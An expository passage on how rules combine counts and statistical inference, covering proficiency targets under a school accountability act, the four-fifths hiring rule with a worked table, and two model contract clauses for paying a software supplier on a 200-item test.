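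If the final target is for every pupil to be proficient, one pupil who isn't is enough to show that the school has missed it. But with the simple formula for a 95% interval, a school with 47 proficient pupils out of 50 would pass, because its range would extend past 100%. Under Wilson's formula, it would fail. By choosing a formula, a state could have decided whether the target required every child to be proficient, without any public debate.

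Congress replaced the Act in 2015. The Act could have avoided much of this difficulty with separate rules for reporting results and for intervening in schools. The yearly results could have been simple counts for parents, and the decision to intervene in a school could have been based on several years of data, with a stated limit on mistakes.

### The four-fifths rule for hiring

US agencies combined a count and a statistical test more openly in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They compare the share of applicants that an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's share is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection method disadvantages that group.

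The agencies then added that a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and that a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. The table shows why they wanted both qualifications. Its last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large against women if the employer's choices had nothing to do with sex.

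| Employer | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate compared with men's | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 60% | 26% |
| Large | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,250 of 5,000 (45%) | 90% | Less than one in a million |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but it would have passed with a ratio of 89% if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man. The large employer passes easily, although chance is a very poor explanation for its results.

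Small employers gain from significance tests, because a few dozen applicants rarely provide enough evidence of a difference. Large employers gain from the four-fifths rule, which can allow a gap that is clearly not due to chance. Rejected applicants would prefer the reverse, with significance tests for large employers and the four-fifths rule for small ones.

The list of people an employer hired is complete, so the ratio describes what happened without any inference. People who sue need inference because they want to show that the selection method caused the result. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court observed that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes it doubtful that an employer hired without regard to race. A significance test can make chance an unlikely explanation, though it can't identify which part of the hiring process is responsible.

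The consequence also suits a mixed rule, because falling below four-fifths doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Under the federal employment statute, a person bringing this kind of claim must show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend it by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An enforcement agency can use the ratio to decide which employers to look at and leave those harder questions for later.

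Because of the qualifications, an employer close to the threshold can't be sure how an agency will treat its figures. This uncertainty is more tolerable in a rule that starts an investigation than in one that automatically imposes a fine.

### Two clauses for the 200-item test

The parties to a contract can avoid these disputes by answering the four questions in the text. Suppose a hospital group is buying software and wants payment to depend on a 200-item test. For a deterministic rule, the contract could read:

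> The supplier earns the fee if the software's recorded score is 180 or more. The recorded score is the number of the 200 items in Schedule A that the grader named there marks correct under that schedule's scoring rules. The auditor will run the configuration in Schedule B once, on 1 March, with one attempt at each item. If a technical failure stops the run, the auditor will resume it at the first unanswered item. An item that still has no readable answer after one retry counts as incorrect. Nobody may remove items or round the score. The parties chose this test because they expect it to predict whether software is useful, but that reason does not affect the result. If either party proves that the log is wrong or that the grader did not follow the scoring rules, the auditor will correct the score. Neither party may rely on other runs, other items or other evidence of the software's ability.

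The first paragraph states the condition and the consequence. The second covers purpose and proof, and prevents either party from reinterpreting the recorded score after a disappointing result.

If the group instead cares about accuracy on a larger set of questions, the contract has to define that set and say what happens when the evidence is unclear. This version uses a list of 7,200 possible items:

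> The supplier earns the fee if it shows that the software's accuracy is at least 90%. Accuracy means the average chance, over the 7,200 items in Schedule C, that the configuration in Schedule B answers an item correctly in one attempt. After the supplier delivers the final version, the auditor will draw 200 of these items at random and run each of them once. The grader and scoring rules in Schedule C apply. The supplier has the burden of proof and meets it with 188 or more correct answers. The parties chose this mark so that software with an accuracy below 90% has less than a 5% chance of passing. They accept that more accurate software may sometimes fail. The auditor will report the score with a 95% Wilson interval. Nobody may add items or repeat the test after seeing the result. If the score is below 188, the supplier has not shown the required accuracy, but the accuracy may still be 90%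 or higher.

The second clause needs the same rules as the first for crashes, missing answers and log errors. It is inferential because the threshold of 188 represents a claim about all 7,200 items, and the parties have agreed how often they are willing to be wrong about that claim.

A score of 181 earns the fee under the first clause but not under the second. The supplier might therefore ask for the first clause, or offer a lower price if the hospital group takes on the burden of proof. If the hospital group had to show that accuracy was below 90%, the pass mark would be 173, and a score of 181 would earn the fee under both clauses.
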